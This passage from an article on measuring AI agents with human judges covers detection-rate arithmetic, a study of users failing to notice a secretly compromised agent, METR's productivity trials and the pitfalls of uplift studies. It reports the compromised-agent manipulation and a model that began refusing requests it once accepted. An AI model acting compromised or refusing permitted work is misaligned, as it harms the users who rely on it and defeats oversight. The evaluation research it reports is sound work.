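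share of approved work that is faulty = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

In this example, the share of approved reports that are faulty is (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. The judges catch most of the faulty reports, but their approval only halves the risk that a report is faulty, from 20% to 10%.

An accountant who checked 100 approved reports would find about 10 faulty, but couldn't tell whether the judges had caught many faults or the agent had made few. If she also checked 100 rejected reports and found 60 faulty, she could scale both samples up to the totals in the table and recover the hit rate of 60%.

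The result also depends on how good the agent is, and judges who were useful with a poor agent may mostly hinder a good one. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports are faulty and the judges are as accurate as before, they approve 8 faulty reports and 882 sound ones, so 0.9% of approved reports are faulty. But they also reject 12 faulty reports and 98 sound ones, so 89% of their rejections are mistakes.

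Researchers who know h and f from planted faults can also work backwards from the share of reports that judges reject, r, to the share that is faulty:

b = (r − f) / (h − f)

With r at 20%, this gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%, as it should. But the answer depends heavily on the hit rate. If real faults are harder to spot than the planted ones, and judges catch only 30% of them, the same 200 rejections mean that half of all the reports are faulty, including 350 of the 800 approved ones (44%). Using planted faults without verifying at least some real work is therefore risky.

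### Noticing a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, planted more serious faults. They recruited 303 people online to use an agent, which the researchers had secretly compromised, for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The manipulation worked in 98.9% of test runs with the model they used, so nearly everyone encountered a fault. Each person did three of nine tasks and then said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

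Participants also saw one of three warnings, assigned at random:

| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the work when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The paper labels its figures inconsistently, but apparently only 2.7% of people who saw just the notice correctly described what had happened, compared with 17.2% of those who saw the interrupting alert.

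The abstract describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the published figures fit together only if it is a share of tasks. The text gives the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables give 183, 60 and 60. Using the tables' group sizes and three tasks per person, people noticed something in 47, 36 and 45 tasks, or 128 of 909 in total, which matches the paper's overall rate of 14.1%. Another table shows that 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed something. People still missed most of the faults, but far more than 8.6% of them became suspicious at some point.

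Li and colleagues report no sessions in which the agent was sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters most when judging whether the warnings helped people detect the fault. If people also reported something unusual in 5% of sound tasks with the notice and 20% with the alert, the fault itself would add 3.6 points with the notice and 5 points with the alert, and the alert would mainly have made people more suspicious of everything. Giving some participants a sound agent, with an occasional false alert, would settle the question.

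The alert seemed to help most where checking was easy. Noticing rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for a travel booking. These differences are rough because the alert group had only about 20 people per task, but a warning plausibly does little for someone who can't quickly follow it up.

At the start, 75% of participants were very or extremely confident that they could identify problems in an AI's output, but they noticed about as many faults as less confident participants did (8.0% against 8.9%). Trust during the task looks like a better predictor than confidence, since participants with low trust in the agent's work noticed something in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for those with more trust. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so noticing a fault may have lowered it.

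The paper also concludes that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users. But with the notice, experts noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) and other users in 33 of 342 (9.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Many people who saw a reminder or an alert but missed the fault said their trust in AI had gone up. One said the warning had improved their "overall sense of safety". A developer who judged the warnings by users' trust would have counted them as a success.

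### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known comparison of people's reports with measured outcomes comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 software developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each, and the tasks took about two hours.

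For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and earned $150 an hour. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

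so a negative value means that AI saved time:

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers estimated afterwards that it had taken them 80 minutes with AI, when it had actually taken 119. Each developer had done about 15 tasks by then, yet their estimate had moved only four percentage points from their forecast.

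The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, as their forecasts for single tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers have to imagine the comparison. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although the researchers found no clear evidence of this.

The developers also supplied the "measured" times, by logging their own hours. Adding up the hours spent on a finished task is easier than guessing how long it would have taken another way, and screen recordings provided a partial check. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

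Another developer usually reviewed each change after it was submitted, and the trial also counted the time spent on corrections towards the total. Time spent after review differed little between the two conditions, which is some evidence that the AI-assisted work wasn't much worse when developers submitted it.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date, among people who knew their code extremely well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, adds that one trial would be weak evidence even if AI had not changed since. If results vary between such trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, and the chance that AI slowed developers down on average was only 66% to 79%.

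The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more certain, at least for these 16 people, because the 20% saving they reported is far outside the measured interval. The trial shows that experienced professionals can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. It doesn't show that developers today misjudge AI by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

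### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real savings were larger than the experiment measured.

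The difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like that and the other half take 2 hours either way. If she submits only the second half, the trial will show no effect, even though AI cuts the total time for one task of each kind from 22 hours to 4.

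Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for an agent, couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI.

These problems all come from giving people something useful and then asking them to do without it. METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would work either with AI or without it throughout. This would stop developers from holding back selected tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

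Surveys avoid the refusals but again have the problem of relying on self-report. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard that would once have taken days, but doing so saves her days only if she would have built it anyway.

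METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of people contacted by email replied.

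METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried to replace people's estimates with a model's. A model judge read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. As with people's estimates, the time without AI is not measured, so researchers need to check the model judge on tasks that people have actually done without AI.

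METR's most recent study, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), let every participant use AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The group with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, because there was only one. However, the result covers only that task, and it shows how the two models compare, not how much either helps over working alone.

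### When people prefer a lower-scoring partner

People can also know how well an AI performed and still prefer another. In Mayer, Song and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants played a computer game in which they and an AI partner caught moving targets for a joint score. The AI partners were much simpler than the agents in the other studies because they followed fixed rules and used no tools. Four of the five took the human player into account. The fifth, called Ignorant, went for the best targets as if it were playing alone.

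Each person played a round with each of two partners and said which they preferred. When targets were scarce, teams with a partner called Ignorant had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. They chose another partner, Omit, in 65% of its pairings, and its teams scored nearly as well. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams did at least as well as Ignorant's, and people still preferred Omit (62% against 23%).

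Mayer and colleagues used a form of the Bradley-Terry model to see what predicted these choices. Neither the human's score nor the AI's score had a noticeable effect. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, partners that took fewer of the targets the person was already chasing. Many complained in written comments that Ignorant was a bad teammate.

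Either measure alone would mislead a developer. Going by preference would rank the highest-scoring partner last, while going by score would mean releasing a partner that four in five people would rather replace, and a high score is worth little if people stop playing. Omit was a good compromise, but finding it took both measures. The difference in team scores was also small, so participants gave up almost nothing by choosing the partner they liked. If Ignorant had doubled the score, more people might have put up with it.

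### What can go wrong in a randomised trial with AI

METR's difficulties are not unusual. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of human uplift, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Fifteen of the 16 studies discussed were randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. The interviews, held in mid-2025, covered chatbots as well as agents, but the problems apply at least as much to agents now.

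The AI can change during a study. An interviewee planning a cybersecurity experiment found that a public model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between groups can remain fair if everyone gets the update at the same time, but it then measures the effect of a changing product. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available throughout the study, and they should record the version used in each session.

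One interviewee argued that a person who has never used generative AI may gain little from it at first, but could do much better after six months of practice. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate how much AI will help the same people a year later. Researchers can test skill beforehand and randomise novices and experienced users separately, which also prevents most of the experts from ending up in the same trial group.

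A control group in a medical trial usually can't get the drug, but a control group with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%, and the measured gain shrinks from 20 points to 15. In general, if a share c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else,

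measured gain = true gain × (1 − c)

In METR's 2025 trial, 54 screen recordings showed 3 cases of control participants using AI against the rules, so this problem was small. Interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Dropping those who confess may remove the control group's most resourceful members, so researchers should report the result with and without them.

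The tasks may also be unlike the work that people care about. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers were 56% faster with AI, but they were building a very basic web server, which probably resembles many programs in a model's training data. Narrow tasks can also understate the gain from AI. One interviewee warned that finding no gain on one route to a goal doesn't rule out a gain on routes that nobody tested. Scoring each part of a long task separately at least shows where AI helped.

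Some of the remedies conflict. A two-hour session in a supervised room keeps the model fixed and stops the control group from using it, but provides little evidence of how people would work with an agent over three months. A three-month trial in a real office is more realistic, but the developer may release two updates in that time, and colleagues in different groups may share techniques.

### When nobody has seen a failure

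A developer may report that an agent never deleted a file in 300 test sessions. If the true rate of deletions is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as the formula for finding usability problems. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the bound 3 / n comes from −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996. After 300 clean sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000, about 0.1%. One failure in n sessions raises the bound to about 4.7 / n.

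The bound holds only if someone would have recognised a failure. If judges notice a share h of failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × h)

If a script compares the files before and after each session, h, the chance of detecting a failure, is close to 1. If detection depends on user reports, and users notice faults as rarely as people in the compromised-agent study who saw only a notice, h is 0.086. After 300 sessions with no reported failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 12%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 3,500 such sessions. If a failure leaves no trace in what the judges are shown, no number of sessions gives any assurance that it didn't happen.

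Three hundred sessions in which ten people file nearly identical claims contain much less information than 300 claims from different people because, like repeated votes from one person, they are not independent. The bound also applies only to the kind of work tested. An agent that always invents a fare when a receipt is unreadable would pass any number of sessions with legible receipts.

### Checks that a study should report

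A reader can judge how far to rely on a study if it reports the following checks, or says that the researchers didn't make them:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Hit rate on planted faults | Judges approve faulty work without noticing |
| False-alarm rate on sound work | Judges, or the warnings they see, are suspicious of everything |
| Independent verification of random samples of approved and rejected work | Judges share a blind spot, or real faults are harder to spot than planted ones |
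| Measured outcome beside people's estimate of it | People misjudge time, accuracy or their own vigilance |
| Performance beside preference | The favourite agent isn't the one that gets the best results |
| Numbers who refused, dropped out or held back tasks | The people or tasks that AI affects most are missing |
| Agent version and settings for every session | Participants used different agents under one name |
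| Participants' prior skill with AI | Results for novices pass for results in general, or one group has more experts |
| AI use in the control group | Contamination makes the effect look smaller |
| How the researchers chose the tasks, with results for each kind | An agent does well only on easy or familiar work |
| Number of independent sessions and the detection rate behind any "no failures" | A small or inattentive test looks like proof of safety |
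| Condition of accepted work after a set period | Faults appear only later |

Few studies have the resources for all of these checks. A set of reports known to be sound or faulty costs little, because researchers can prepare it once and reuse it with each new group of judges, as long as the answers don't leak. Following accepted work is slow and expensive, and the developer may replace the agent before the results arrive. But it can catch errors that judges can't see in the work itself, such as a hotel bill in a June expense report that the agent had already claimed in March.
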